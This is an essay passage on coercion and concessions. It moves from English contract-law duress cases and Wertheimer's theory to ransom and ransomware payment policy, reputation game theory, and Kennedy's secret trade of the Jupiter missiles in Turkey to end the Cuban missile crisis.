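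The *Cenk K* case involved both an honest renegotiation and a dishonest one. The charterers could no longer meet the shipping date fixed by the Chinese buyers, who would agree to a later date only at a lower price. The charterers were under great pressure to accept, just as they were when the owners demanded a waiver. But the buyers had not caused the delay, and they had not agreed to buy late goods. This gave the charterers a reason, independent of any threat, to accept a lower price, so their concession to the buyers was principled. They had no such reason to give up their claims against the owners, who had caused the problem by breaking their contract.

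Estates Gazette reports a case about a manufacturer whose van production would have stopped within 24 hours, at a cost of more than £500,000 a day, if it had lost its supply. The court let it cancel the agreement it had made and recover its money. Judges in such cases consider how the parties behaved, including whether anyone broke or threatened to break a contract, whether the victim protested, and whether it later treated the new agreement as binding.

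A supplier whose costs have risen so much that it really will go bankrupt is harder to classify. If it tells its customer that it can't deliver at the old price, it is giving a warning in Schelling's sense, because deliveries would stop whether or not it hoped to get more money. It would still be breaking its contract. The customer may do better to pay more than to hold a claim against a bankrupt company. Paying is unlikely to encourage other suppliers to go bankrupt, but it may encourage them to pretend that they are about to.

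### Wertheimer's two tests

Alan Wertheimer built a general theory of coercion on this kind of law. On his theory, a person is coerced if the other side's proposal is wrongful and leaves them no acceptable choice. *Legal and Extra-Legal Voluntariness* takes a test of the same form from contract law, under which someone agrees involuntarily only if another person compels them to agree and is wrong to do so. We have to judge the two conditions separately. If a proposal counted as wrongful just because the other person had to accept it, the requirement of wrongfulness would add nothing.

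Kafco passes both tests because it had no acceptable choice and Atlas wronged it by threatening to break a promise. The theory also explains why Murphy did not coerce his fellow shareholders. They could have kept a valuable company, and he had never promised to sell his shares.

Times Travel clearly passes the test about choice, but whether it passes the other test depends on what counts as wrong. If only a threat to do something unlawful is wrong, the airline did not coerce the agent. If it is also wrong to use a lawful threat to escape a debt you know you owe, the answer depends on whether the airline believed it owed the money. And if it is wrong to exploit someone's dependence to escape a debt you should have paid, the airline coerced the agent even though it honestly believed it owed nothing.

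The theory shows where these views disagree, but it doesn't settle which is right. Zimmerman's complaint about moral baselines applies here too, since we have to decide who was in the right before we can say whether anyone was coerced. *Moralized Theories of Coercion* criticises Wertheimer's version in particular, and looks for an alternative both to theories like his and to the older idea that coercion overpowers the victim's will. That older idea doesn't fit Times Travel well either, because the father knew he was signing away the agent's claims and made a sensible choice between two bad outcomes.

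Keeping the two tests apart also makes the ticket allocation harder to assess. The agent's dependence on the airline cannot by itself make the proposal wrongful, but the airline deliberately increased that dependence by cutting the allocation, and Burrows counts this against the airline. We can accommodate his view by treating the cut as something the airline did to the agent, separate from how desperate the agent was afterward. Zimmerman distinguishes the kidnapper from the other factory owner on the island for much the same reason.

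### Hard bargaining by the powerful

Atlas lost because it had promised to deliver, whereas the airline had promised very little, and its lawyer admitted that the contract was one-sided. This difference suggests an objection to the law of duress as a whole, which is that it gives the least protection to those who need it most. A company strong enough to insist on a contract it can end with a month's notice never has to threaten a breach.

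English judges know that the law leaves "many forms of socially objectionable conduct unchecked", as Hodge puts it, quoting Jack Beatson, a law professor who later became a judge. Beatson and Hodge defend this by arguing that businesses need to know which contracts will hold. If judges could cancel any contract that a much stronger party had forced through, they would be deciding case by case what counts as acceptable business, and dominant suppliers would not know which of their contracts were safe. Hodge thinks Parliament should regulate monopolies.

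Times Travel had also chosen to build its business around one airline without legal safeguards. Like workers who move to a remote town for a job, it faced a hold-up problem. It might have protected itself by insisting on a longer contract, but that answer is rather weak because the agent would have needed bargaining power to get one.

The argument from certainty works best for prices, because a court that asked whether every price was fair would have no obvious place to stop. The argument works less well for the waiver. Burrows's test would affect only companies that know they have no defence, and those companies have little need for certainty about whether they can keep the proceeds. The argument also does not explain why the airline could refuse to let the agent take the draft away. Hodge describes an Ontario case in which the court thought it important that a consultant had been free to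 take a draft agreement away, which gave him time to get legal advice.

English law protects weak bargainers in some other ways. Courts can set aside an unconscionable bargain, in which one side exploits the other's weakness, such as illness or ignorance, in a morally culpable way. Burrows says a company's very weak bargaining position might conceivably count as such a weakness, but Times Travel did not argue that. Judges have also cut the price a tug captain extracted from a ship's captain in an emergency, although special rules apply to rescues at sea.

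Courts have continued to reject duress claims over commercial pressure. In January 2026 Stone considered a borrower who said he had signed a loan agreement under duress. The judge found that he and the lender were "well-matched businessmen" with their own solicitors, and that nobody had put illegitimate pressure on him. In February Bird rejected a similar defence from a company that had borrowed about €2.5 million. The company had made its payments for 11 months, asked for more time, and complained of pressure only after the loan was due. The judge found that the company had created any urgency itself and could probably have borrowed elsewhere.

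The weaker side can also lose in American courts, even though American law recognises a general duty of good faith in carrying out contracts. In May 2026 a New York judge dismissed an economic duress claim by borrowers who wanted to escape a forbearance agreement, in which a lender agrees to hold off enforcing a debt (Eilender, Kissane and colleagues, 2026, *Court Holds That Bank's Threats To Withhold Funding And Commence Foreclosure Cannot Support Economic Duress*).

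The kind of threat mattered in a larger dispute, *The Law Debenture Trust Corporation plc v Ukraine* (2023). Ukraine borrowed $3 billion from Russia in 2013 and later refused to repay it, saying that Russia had used trade restrictions and threats of force to make it take the loan instead of signing an agreement with the European Union. A majority of the UK Supreme Court held that trade restrictions are a normal part of dealings between states and could not amount to duress. It held that threats of force could amount to duress, because carrying them out would kill people and destroy property. Ukraine could therefore take that part of its defence to trial, where the lender's side would have to prove that any such threats had not contributed to Ukraine's decision. Lord Carnwath disagreed with separating the economic and physical threats because he saw them as parts of a single course of action.

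## Paying ransom for hostages and for data

A company that signs a contract under duress can ask a court to cancel it, but someone who pays a kidnapper rarely gets the money back, even though the demand was clearly wrongful. The kidnapper has left his victims worse off on any sensible baseline, and no standard of fairness entitles him to payment. Paying may still be the right thing to do. People who disagree about whether to pay mostly disagree about precedent, meaning how one payment affects what other kidnappers do.

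In the 1790s, the US Congress sent $1 million to free ships and crews that pirates from Algiers had captured. Pirates from Tripoli then also demanded payment. Over the next 20 years, pirates took another 700 Americans, according to War on the Rocks, a magazine about security policy.

### What a refusal has to prevent

Suppose a gang uses ransomware to encrypt a firm's files and demands $100,000 for the key. Rebuilding the files would cost the firm $500,000. If *h* is the cost of refusing and *r* the cost of paying, refusing costs the firm *h* − *r*, or $400,000, more than paying. Refusing is therefore worthwhile only if it deters future demands that would together have cost more than $400,000. If each would also have cost $100,000, the refusal has to deter more than four of them. The policy test is more favorable to refusing, because it assumes that the gang knew the firm's reputation before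 it attacked.

The savings from a refusal may also go to others. Suppose there are twenty similar firms, and one firm's refusal would deter six later demands, each equally likely to have fallen on any of the twenty. Together the firms would save $600,000, which is more than the $400,000 the refusal costs. But the firm that refuses pays the whole cost and can expect only a twentieth of the savings, or $30,000. It does better to give in, and so does each of the other firms when it receives a demand.

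Hostages are in a worse position, since a hostage may die if his government refuses to pay, and the refusal protects strangers who will never know they would otherwise have been kidnapped. The economist Todd Sandler, quoted in *Study says paying terrorist kidnappers doesn't pay off* (Horner, 2016), estimates that every hostage recovered by giving in leads to about one more kidnapping, so "you're essentially trading one for one".

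Even if that is right, the result depends on what happens to the second hostage. If his government refuses and he dies, paying for the first has only moved the death to another person and given the kidnappers money. If his government pays too, both hostages come home, but the kidnappers have two ransoms and a reason to take a third hostage. A government that plans to pay every time should consider all the kidnappings and ransoms that would follow.

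### The chain-store paradox

Standard game theory does not support the idea that a government facing many kidnappers can gain by refusing to pay the first few, to show the rest that kidnapping its citizens brings no money. The German economist Reinhard Selten found this in *The Chain Store Paradox* (1974), which considers a shop with branches in many towns and local businesses deciding whether to compete with it. The same reasoning applies to ransom, with the government in the shop's position and the kidnappers in that of the local businesses.

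In this example, twenty gangs decide in turn whether to kidnap someone, and each gang sees what happened to the earlier ones. The payoffs below follow the version of Selten's game in *Reputation and Imperfect Information* (Kreps and Wilson, 1982), with 1 standing for *h* − *r*, the extra loss from refusing.

| | Gang | Government |
|---|---|---|
| No kidnapping | 0 | 2 |
| Kidnapping, and the government pays | 0.5 | 0 |
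| Kidnapping, and the government refuses | −0.5 | −1 |

When the twentieth and last gang has a hostage, the government does better to pay, because there are no later gangs to deter. The gang can predict this, so it takes a hostage. Since the twentieth gang will strike whatever happens, refusing to pay the nineteenth would deter nobody either. The nineteenth gang knows this, so it also takes a hostage, and the government pays again. The same reasoning applies to each earlier gang, so all twenty take hostages and the government pays every time.

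Few people would expect a real government or chain store to behave like this. Selten called the disagreement between the theory and plausible behaviour disturbing, and thought explaining it would require a theory of limited rationality.

Kreps and Wilson kept the players rational but made the gangs slightly unsure whom they were facing. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that the government is "tough", meaning that it would rather refuse than pay. An ordinary government now has a reason to refuse early demands, because the gangs cannot tell it from a tough one until it first pays.

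With the payoffs above, a gang kidnaps only if the chance of refusal is below a half. If the government has never paid and nobody has yet tested it, the chances in Kreps and Wilson's equilibrium are as follows.

| Gangs left, including this one | Chance of refusal | What the gang expects from a kidnapping |
|---|---|---|
| Five or more | 100% | −0.5 |
| Four | 80% | −0.3 |
| Three | 40% | +0.1 |

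The first seventeen gangs leave the government's citizens alone, so the government gets 34, compared with nothing in Selten's version. The eighteenth gang takes a hostage. If the government refuses to pay, the nineteenth gang raises its estimate of the probability that the government is tough from 10 to 25 per cent, because a tough government always refuses and an ordinary one would have refused only a third of the time.

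Milgrom and Roberts (1982) reached a similar conclusion in the same issue of the journal, using models with more commercial detail. Both results hold even if the defender isn't tough, as long as challengers think it might be. The models assume that challengers know the defender's record. They also assume that the same defender bears the loss from refusing now and gains from being left alone later, which was not true of the twenty firms.

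Kidnappers can build reputations too. Kreps and Wilson also studied a defender and a single repeated challenger who are each unsure about the other. Both may keep fighting at a loss, hoping the other gives up first. Something like this may happen when kidnappers who hold several hostages kill one to frighten the other hostages' families into paying. The killing then shows the kidnappers' determination, just as refusing to pay shows the government's.

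### What happened to countries that refused

In 1973 the Palestinian group Black September took two American diplomats hostage in Khartoum. It demanded, among other things, the release of the man who had killed Senator Robert Kennedy. President Nixon told a press conference that the United States would not give in to blackmail, and within hours the kidnappers killed both diplomats and a Belgian official. Jenkins (2018) explains in a review for the RAND research institute, *Does the U.S. No-Concessions Policy Deter Kidnappings of Americans?*, that Nixon's answer to one reporter's question became general policy.

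In a 2016 study, Sandler and his colleagues Patrick Brandt and Justin George tried to measure the effect of such policies using records of politically motivated kidnappings worldwide between 1978 and 2013. They compared the United States and Britain, which say they will not pay, with the rest of the European Union and with ten countries said to pay, including France, Germany, Italy and Spain. They used a statistical model to find dates when the rate of kidnappings changed and to estimate the contribution of earlier concessions.

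They found that concessions to kidnappers encouraged 64 to 87 per cent more kidnappings from 2001 to 2013, depending on the group of countries, and 26 to 57 per cent more over the whole period. They concluded that the United States and Britain had avoided an 87 per cent rise in the typical rate of kidnappings of their citizens by holding to their policy.

The countries behaved less differently than their reputations suggest. Jenkins gives the share of cases in which somebody made a concession:

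| Nationality of hostages | 1978–2000 | 2001–2013 |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 23.1% | 10.7% |
| United Kingdom | 10.9% | 10.4% |
| Rest of the European Union | 18.8% | 21.1% |
| Ten countries said to pay | 20.2% | 23.8% |

Before 2001, kidnappers won concessions more often for Americans than for citizens of the countries known for paying, though governments other than the American one sometimes made those concessions. The Reagan administration also secretly sold weapons to Iran in return for help in freeing Americans held in Lebanon. As the kidnappers released hostages, they took more, so they always had some left to trade. In Kreps and Wilson's model, one such deal is enough to end a reputation for toughness.

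Jenkins, who has studied hostage-taking since the 1970s, doubts that the American policy deters anyone. The database he used lists 356 Americans kidnapped between 1970 and 2016. He sees no clear pattern in the figures by decade, which were 78 in the 1970s, 66 in the 1980s and at least 118 in the 1990s. The database also lists 149 Britons, 143 French citizens and 108 Germans over the whole period, which puts the two countries most firmly against paying, the United States and Britain, at the top.

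He suggests that kidnappers may not know the policy, may not believe it, or may have no reason to care. Someone who wants publicity gets it whether or not the government pays. In 118 of the American cases nobody knows who the kidnappers were. Most seem to have been criminals after cash, and they could get it from a family or an employer, since the United States lets private people pay.

These two sets of findings conflict less than they seem to, because the researchers asked different questions. Jenkins mainly compares how many citizens each country lost, and Americans may lead the list because so many of them are abroad and so many groups hate their government. Brandt, George and Sandler ask how many more the United States would have lost if it had paid. Sandler himself thinks Americans will be the first target whatever their government does.

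Researchers still disagree about whether kidnappers choose victims by nationality. Two other studies that Jenkins reviews found little sign that they do. One, by Seth Loertscher and Daniel Milton at West Point, concluded that jihadist groups mostly take whichever Westerners they come across. The other, New America's *To Pay Ransom or Not to Pay Ransom?*, found no clear link between a country's ransom policy and how many of its citizens were kidnapped. Many kidnappings after 2001 happened in former French colonies in North Africa, where Europeans were easier to find than Americans. That could make it look as though the Europeans' payments had attracted the kidnappers.

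If kidnappers take whoever is nearest, a ransom encourages them to take more people of every nationality. Most of the people harmed by one country's payments, or protected by its refusals, would then be citizens of other countries. A comparison between nationalities would miss this effect, so it cannot show that ransoms are harmless. Jenkins thinks the evidence that concessions encourage kidnapping is better than the evidence that refusing them prevents it. In Brazil, for example, the government freed 15 prisoners in 1969 in exchange for the American ambassador. It freed 40 for the German ambassador the next year, and then 70 for the Swiss ambassador.

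Refusing to pay seems to make hostages more likely to be killed. Loertscher and Milton found that jihadist groups killed 47 per cent of the Americans they held and 32 per cent of the Britons, compared with 12 per cent of other Westerners. Hatred of the United States may explain part of the difference, but the same groups were also hostile to France and released French hostages much more often.

Kidnapping declined most clearly where the authorities caught the kidnappers. Uruguay refused demands and Brazil accepted them, but kidnappings fell in both countries by the mid-1970s as governments destroyed the groups responsible, often brutally. Inside the United States, families routinely pay ransoms, often with help from the FBI, yet the crime stays rare because kidnappers can expect prison. These families give in only because of a threat, but police who later catch the kidnapper can stop the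 payment from becoming a profitable precedent.

### A market with insurers in it

Argentina's government refused to bargain with urban guerrillas in the 1970s, so the guerrillas began kidnapping company executives instead. Ransom demands rose from tens of thousands of dollars to tens of millions. A company that badly wanted its manager back had little reason to consider how its payment would affect the next company.

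An insurer does have a reason, because it may have sold policies to both companies, and a large ransom today raises what it will have to pay later. Anja Shortland, a political economist who studies the ransom trade, argues that insurers use this position to keep ransoms low and predictable. She describes payment as an orderly practice in which experienced people settle on a going rate, rather than a panicked family handing over everything it owns.

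In the 1990s Jenkins worked for Kroll, a security firm that sent negotiators to kidnappings on behalf of the insurer AIG. His team dealt with a new kidnapping about every two weeks and once had nine ransom negotiations going at once. By then insurers commonly kept their own teams of negotiators.

The cost of a payment's precedent to future victims depends on how many more demands follow and how large they are. Insurers can limit the size even if they do nothing about the number. In the example of the twenty firms, a ransom of $20,000 that led to six more of the same size would cost the others $120,000 instead of $600,000. Refusing would cost the firm $480,000 more than paying and save the others only $120,000, so refusing would no longer be worthwhile even for the group as a whole.

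The objection is that insurers need kidnapping to continue, because otherwise nobody would buy their policies. Clendenin argues in a law-journal comment that insurers make the American policy ineffective by helping companies pay. She quotes a journalist who saw an "unintentional conspiracy" in which kidnappers, victims and insurers had found a level that suited them all. Low ransoms may also keep kidnapping going by making payment easy. Both views could be right, since an insurer can hold ransoms down without wanting kidnapping to end. Shortland's argument is strongest for criminals who want a steady income, and applies much less to terrorists who want prisoners released or who will spend even a small ransom on weapons.

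### Whether to ban ransomware payments

Ransomware resembles the criminal side of kidnapping, and victims seem to be paying less often. Help Net Security's *UK to ban ransomware payments for public sector, critical infrastructure orgs* (2026) reports an estimate by Chainalysis, a company that traces cryptocurrency, that fewer than 30 per cent of victims paid in 2025, the lowest share on record. Total payments fell for a second year, to about $820 million. However, Chainalysis sells its tracing services, and nobody can count victims who keep quiet. The British government reports that cyber attacks cost organisations almost £15 billion a year and hit 43 per cent of businesses in 2025, but these figures cover all kinds of attack and do not show how many victims paid.

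On 3 December 2026 the UK government announced that it would ban ransomware payments by public bodies, such as hospitals, schools and councils, and by operators of critical infrastructure, such as power stations. Government departments are already forbidden to pay. The Cabinet Office's *Government to make UK hardest place in the world to conduct ransomware* describes the ban as a way to discourage attacks "that will not yield any financial benefits". Medium and large private companies could still pay but would have to report attacks.

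The ban is not yet law. Ministers consulted on it in early 2025 and confirmed in July that they would pursue it. The 2026 King's Speech, which set out planned legislation, did not include the ban but did announce the National Security Bill, and ministers now intend to put the ban in that bill. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Plans Ransomware Payment Ban and Mandatory Reporting For Firms* notes that the government gave no timetable and did not explain how it would enforce the ban, though the BBC reported that organisations could face fines.

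The case for a ban follows from the example of the twenty firms. Each victim has reason to pay even when all of them would gain if nobody did, and a law can make them all refuse. A ban also works as a commitment in Schelling's sense. A hospital manager who says she will never pay may change her mind during an attack, but a gang has more reason to believe her if paying is illegal. In the consultation, 72 per cent of respondents supported the ban and 60 per cent expected it to deter attacks on the organisations it covered, according to Mondaq's *The UK's Ransomware Strategy*. These are opinions, and the respondents were not a random sample.

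Critics doubt that gangs will notice. In early 2025 the Royal United Services Institute, a London think tank, brought together 38 people from industry and government to discuss the proposals. Some pointed out that most attackers take whatever victims they can find, and that British victims are probably a single-digit percentage of the world total. If the figure is 5 per cent and 30 per cent of victims everywhere now pay, ending all British payments would lower the worldwide rate only to 28.5 per cent. A gang that attacks at random would hardly change its plans, but one that chooses its targets would have good reason to avoid British hospitals. The dispute therefore depends on how far attackers choose their targets, which is also the uncertain point in the evidence on hostages.

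Gangs that do choose their targets may attack someone else. Computer Weekly's *Ransomware bans won't stop ransomware. Resilience might* predicts that they will turn to private companies, suppliers and smaller firms with weaker defences, much as Argentina's guerrillas turned to executives. An organisation covered by the ban could also lose a service if a gang attacked one of its suppliers. Extending the ban to everyone would leave gangs no exempt victims to switch to, but it would put many more victims at risk of ruin. Italy and Colombia banned ransoms for kidnapping for a time with little apparent effect, and Jenkins warns that such laws can drive negotiations underground and make criminals of victims' families.

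Two American states have banned public bodies from paying ransoms, North Carolina from 2021 and later Florida. In the first half of 2022, ransomware hit ten public bodies in North Carolina, and none of them paid. Panda Security's *UK Government Leads Global Fight Against Ransomware with Public Sector Payment Ban* reports that the rate of attacks has gone up and down since the law took effect. The law may therefore have stopped payments without stopping attacks. Panda sells security software, and a few months in one state are weak evidence either way.

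Better backups make refusing cheaper whatever other victims do. If the firm in the first example could restore its files for $80,000, it would refuse to pay $100,000 even if that deterred nobody. Backups do not help when a gang threatens to publish private records it has copied, a case the British ban would reportedly also cover. But paying is worth less in that case, because the victim cannot check that the gang has deleted its copies. If there is a chance *q* that the gang will publish anyway, refusing costs only (1 − *q*)*h* − *r* more than paying. If *h* is $500,000, *r* is $100,000 and *q* is 50%, the difference is $150,000, so deterring two later demands would be enough to justify refusing.

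Hospitals are the hardest cases. The National Cyber Security Centre's *UK to lead crackdown on cyber criminals with ransomware measures* reports that a health service organisation identified an attack as one factor in a patient's death. Under a ban, the next patient would bear that risk so that gangs will leave other hospitals alone. An exemption for emergencies would spare that patient, but gangs would learn that the way to get paid is to put lives in danger. According to Rankiteo's *UK Ransomware Payment Ban to Come with Exemptions*, the security minister, Dan Jarvis, said in December 2025 that there would be exemptions for national security. The wider these exemptions are, the more an attacker can hope that his victim will qualify for one.

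## The missile trade that ended the Cuban crisis

To end the Cuban missile crisis in October 1962, President John F. Kennedy promised that the United States would not invade Cuba and would take its missiles out of Turkey. In return, the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, took his nuclear missiles out of Cuba. A government that pays a ransom may show other kidnappers that it pays, and Kennedy had a similar worry about the Turkish concession, so he kept it secret. For more than 25 years, American officials maintained that Khrushchev had received only the promise not to invade.

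### What the two sides agreed

The crisis began when American spy planes photographed missile sites that Soviet troops were building in Cuba. On 22 October Kennedy announced the discovery and ordered the navy to stop further weapons from reaching the island, a blockade he called a quarantine. The blockade did not remove the missiles already there, and some of his advisers wanted to bomb the sites or invade.

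In a letter to Kennedy on 26 October 1962, Khrushchev asked him to declare that the United States would not invade Cuba or support anyone else who tried. Khrushchev said Soviet military specialists would then have no reason to stay there. On 27 October he asked for more. In a letter he made public, he offered to remove the Soviet missiles from Cuba if the United States removed its own from Turkey. The same day, a Soviet crew in Cuba shot down an American U-2 spy plane and killed the pilot.

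Kennedy accepted the terms of the first letter and avoided those of the second. In his public reply to Khrushchev (1962), he agreed to end the quarantine and give assurances against an invasion, once the United Nations had arrangements in place to supervise the removal of the missiles. That evening his brother Robert, the attorney general, met the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin.

Dobrynin reported in his cable to the Soviet Foreign Ministry about the meeting (1962) that he had asked about Turkey himself. Robert Kennedy replied that if this was the only obstacle, the president saw no insurmountable difficulty. Kennedy said that removing the missiles would take four or five months, and that the president could say nothing about it in public because NATO had formally approved the missiles and a one-sided American announcement would tear the alliance apart.

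On 28 October Khrushchev announced that he was withdrawing the missiles from Cuba but did not mention Turkey. In a private letter to Kennedy the same day, he said he had left Turkey out because Kennedy wanted him to, but that his public terms assumed Kennedy had agreed to a deal on the American missiles there.

| | Soviet Union | United States |
|---|---|---|
| In public | Removes its missiles from Cuba | Ends the quarantine and gives an assurance against invading Cuba |
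| In private | Keeps quiet about Turkey | Removes its missiles from Turkey in four or five months |

### Was there a deal?

Robert Kennedy's records contradict Dobrynin's. In his memorandum for Secretary of State Dean Rusk (1962), Kennedy wrote that he had told Dobrynin there could be "no quid pro quo". The typescript includes a sentence about settling the matter in four or five months, but somebody crossed it out by hand.

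Dobrynin and Robert Kennedy also disagreed about what happened on 30 October, when Kennedy handed back Khrushchev's private letter. Dobrynin reported in a telegram that day that Kennedy had confirmed the "understanding" on Turkey but refused to put it in writing, because such a letter might surface one day and damage his career. In his memorandum to Rusk about the same conversation (1962), Kennedy claimed to have repeated that there could never be any deal over the Turkish bases.

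Dobrynin's version is easier to believe. Robert Kennedy was anxious to leave no trace of a promise, so he had good reason to deny it in his memorandum. In 1989 Theodore Sorensen, the president's former speechwriter and the editor of Robert Kennedy's memoir, admitted that he had cut a "very explicit" reference to the deal from the book. The National Security Archive, a research group in Washington, publishes his admission alongside the rival accounts.

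It also includes an account from Rusk, who maintained that the missiles were coming out anyway and that Robert Kennedy was only supposed to pass this on as information. If Rusk was right, the president did not concede anything.

Several memoirs claim that Kennedy ordered the missiles removed before the crisis, but nobody has found such an order. Bernstein (1980) examined the claim in *The Cuban Missile Crisis*. Kennedy had inherited the commitment to deploy the missiles, called Jupiters, from President Eisenhower, but his own administration installed them in late 1961, and they became operational only about July 1962. In August he asked the Defense Department what could be done to get them out of Turkey, which Bernstein points out was a question and not an order. Kennedy had wanted the Jupiters gone before the crisis, but he promised to remove them only because of it.

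### Deterring, compelling and sharing a risk

Schelling distinguished between deterring someone, which means persuading them not to start something, and compelling them, which means making them act or undo what they have done. A government that wants to deter an attack can make its threat and wait, but one that wants to compel usually has to set a deadline, because otherwise the other side can keep delaying. Giving in is also more obvious under compulsion. A country that has been deterred can claim it never meant to attack, but Khrushchev had to load his missiles onto ships in view of American planes.

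In September, Kennedy had tried to deter Khrushchev by warning him not to put offensive missiles in Cuba. By late October, Kennedy had to compel him to remove them. Robert Kennedy told Dobrynin that the United States needed an answer the next day. According to Dobrynin, he called this "a request, and not an ultimatum", but Robert Kennedy's own account adds that he said the United States would remove the bases if the Soviet Union did not. If the president really preferred bombing the bases to leaving them there, that statement was a warning in Schelling's sense and not a threat.

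Dobrynin also reported that Robert Kennedy said the Soviet government would undoubtedly respond to an attack on Cuba by striking somewhere in Europe, and that millions would die. This remark weakened the American position. Richard Ned Lebow and Janice Gross Stein, whose commentary the National Security Archive reprints, argue that it gave Khrushchev a reason to doubt that the Americans would attack, so it was illogical if Kennedy was only trying to frighten him. They think Kennedy was asking for help in avoiding a war that neither side wanted.

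Schelling's account of brinkmanship, a word he used more broadly than Armstrong did, explains why such an appeal made sense. *Veto Bargaining with Incomplete Information and Risk Preference* (Hwang, 2025) quotes his description of a competition in which one side starts something that may get out of hand, usually at a risk to both: "The risk is intended, but not the disaster." Khrushchev had much the same idea when he told Kennedy that they were pulling on two ends of a knotted rope, and that the knot might become too tight for either of them to untie. The shooting down of the U-2 was an example of events getting out of hand, since the officers responsible had not asked Moscow.

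Suppose Khrushchev would gain 1 if Kennedy backed down instead of him, and would lose 100 in a war. If each day of waiting brings a 0.5 per cent chance of war, he loses 0.5 on average by waiting another day. He should hold out only if he thinks Kennedy is more than 50 per cent likely to give way that day. Suppose the promise about Turkey then makes withdrawing half as painful. He would now gain only 0.5 if Kennedy backed down, so even if he were certain that Kennedy would give way, he would only break even by holding out. A more frightening threat might also have persuaded him to withdraw, but only by making war more likely for both countries.

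These figures are invented, but Lebow and Stein reach a similar conclusion from the documents. They argue that pressure and concession together succeeded where pressure alone might have failed.

### Principled concession or capitulation?

The Jupiters had little military value. They took hours to fire, were inaccurate, and had such thin skins that a sniper could disable one with a bullet. Bernstein concludes that they were useful only for striking first, which made them a tempting target. A congressional committee had recommended in February 1961 that the United States send a submarine carrying Polaris missiles instead, because the Soviet Union would have trouble finding it.

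General Lauris Norstad, the departing American commander in Europe, objected that removing the Jupiters would weaken "our nuclear capability" (quoted in Burr and Nuti 2023, *The Jupiter Missiles and the Endgame of the Cuban Missile Crisis*, part 2). The United States withdrew its Jupiters from Italy as well as Turkey, so military planners had to reassign the targets of 45 missiles.

The missiles mattered more as a sign of commitment. The Turkish government valued the prestige they brought, and in June 1961 a State Department official advised against cancelling them because doing so might look weak after Khrushchev's harsh treatment of Kennedy at their Vienna meeting. Kennedy probably installed them partly to protect his reputation for firmness, and in October 1962 he had to find a way to give them up without damaging it.

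The exchange was reciprocal, but the risks were unequal. Khrushchev gave up his missiles first and in public, in return for a conditional assurance about Cuba and an unwritten promise about Turkey that he could not have enforced. Kennedy kept the promise, though slightly late. On 25 April 1963, almost six months after the meeting, Secretary of Defense Robert McNamara told the president in a handwritten note that the last Jupiter missile in Turkey "came down yesterday".

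Khrushchev also appealed to fairness. He wrote that Americans were alarmed by missiles 90 miles from their coast, but Turkey bordered the Soviet Union. He asked why only one of the two countries had a right to be free of such weapons. In a transcript that the History News Network quotes, Kennedy acknowledges to his advisers that to any rational man "it will look like a very fair trade".

One good objection is that Khrushchev installed his missiles secretly while his government denied it, whereas NATO had approved its missiles openly. This is a reason to blame him, but it does not make Soviet security matter less. Another good objection is that Kennedy was trading away something that partly belonged to an ally. Under the 1959 agreement, Turkey owned the Jupiters and the United States owned only the warheads, yet Rusk had to tell Kennedy that nobody had discussed the trade with the Turkish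 government.

Whether Khrushchev was extorting the concession depends on why he had put missiles in Cuba. If he put them there to get a concession for removing them, he resembles the profiteer who plays music he dislikes. If he wanted to protect Cuba or reduce the American lead in nuclear weapons, he is closer to the music lover, and an American reputation for never trading would not have stopped him. In his first letter he asked only for Cuba's safety and claimed he had sent arms for no other reason, which supports the second reading. He had an obvious motive for claiming this, but if he had sent the missiles to trade them for the Jupiters, he would probably have mentioned the Jupiters sooner.

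On balance, Kennedy's promise to remove the Jupiters was a principled concession. He had reasons to remove them that did not depend on the crisis, he received something more valuable in return, and a neutral observer could have thought the demand fair. His treatment of Turkey is harder to defend. Before the crisis he had left the missiles in place because Turkey objected to removing them, and he overrode those objections because he was afraid of war.

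### What secrecy protected and what it cost

Kennedy's advisers worried about setting a precedent as well as about Turkey. Notes held by the JFK Library record that at a meeting on 27 October, Paul Nitze, a senior defence official, predicted that the Soviet Union would next demand the removal of nuclear weapons from the whole NATO area. Keeping the trade secret prevented other governments from learning from it. But Khrushchev knew what he had obtained and was the person most able to try again, so secrecy could discourage him only by denying him a public victory.

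Secrecy also protected the Kennedys at home. Nine American officials knew of the promise, according to the first part of Burr and Nuti's study. The administration told everyone else that it was modernising by replacing obsolete missiles with Polaris submarines, which was partly true. McNamara and Rusk told Congress there had been no trade, and Kennedy denied it to the Italian prime minister.

Turkey still had to agree. Its defence minister told McNamara that removing the missiles would leave his country feeling alone. The Americans offered fighter-bombers earlier than planned, sent a Polaris submarine to visit the port of Izmir, and reversed planned cuts in military aid. İsmet İnönü, who had been prime minister at the time, told the Turkish parliament in 1970 that his government had learned of a deal in 1963.

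The secrecy also hurt Khrushchev, because he appeared to have retreated for very little. Critics of Kennedy asked why he had left Khrushchev to choose between public humiliation and war when an open trade was available. Rusk revealed in 1987 that Kennedy had prepared a way for the United Nations to propose such a trade, but we cannot know whether Kennedy would have used it.

The official story credited firmness with ending the crisis. The National Security Archive's *The Cuban Missile Crisis Cover-Up* (2022) traces much of that story to a magazine article of December 1962, which quoted Rusk's remark that the two sides had been "eyeball to eyeball" and the other side had blinked. The article also accused Adlai Stevenson, the ambassador to the United Nations, of having "wanted a Munich" because he had proposed trading bases. Kennedy had made roughly the trade Stevenson suggested, yet according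 to the historian Gregg Herken, he wrote that line into the draft himself.

Anyone who believed the story would have concluded that a president can end a nuclear crisis by refusing to bargain. Vice President Lyndon Johnson was not among the nine, and he became president a year later. The false lesson's influence on later decisions is hard to measure, but for decades people who argued for compromise could not cite their best example.

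### The comparison with Munich

In September 1938, after Hitler threatened to invade Czechoslovakia, Britain, France and Italy agreed at Munich that Germany could take the Sudetenland, a Czechoslovak border region where about three million German speakers lived. The Czechoslovak government had no seat at the conference and had to accept the result. German troops occupied Prague in March 1939, and Hitler invaded Poland that September.

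The Munich and Cuban settlements both gave away something that belonged partly or wholly to an ally. Hitler's demand even had a claim to fairness, since many people in Britain thought that German speakers should be free to join Germany. But Hitler offered only not to start the war he was threatening, while Khrushchev removed missiles from Cuba. The Sudetenland also contained most of Czechoslovakia's border fortifications, so handing it over made the next demand much harder to resist. Removing the Jupiters did not make it harder for the United States to refuse Khrushchev's next demand.

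The comparison therefore suggests asking whether a concession makes the other side stronger and whether that side also gives something up. It can't show that refusing Hitler in 1938 would have prevented war, because he might have invaded Czechoslovakia that autumn. It also doesn't show that he attacked Poland because Britain and France had backed down. Researchers have had to look at many more cases to find out whether backing down generally invites further challenges.

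### Does backing down invite later challenges?

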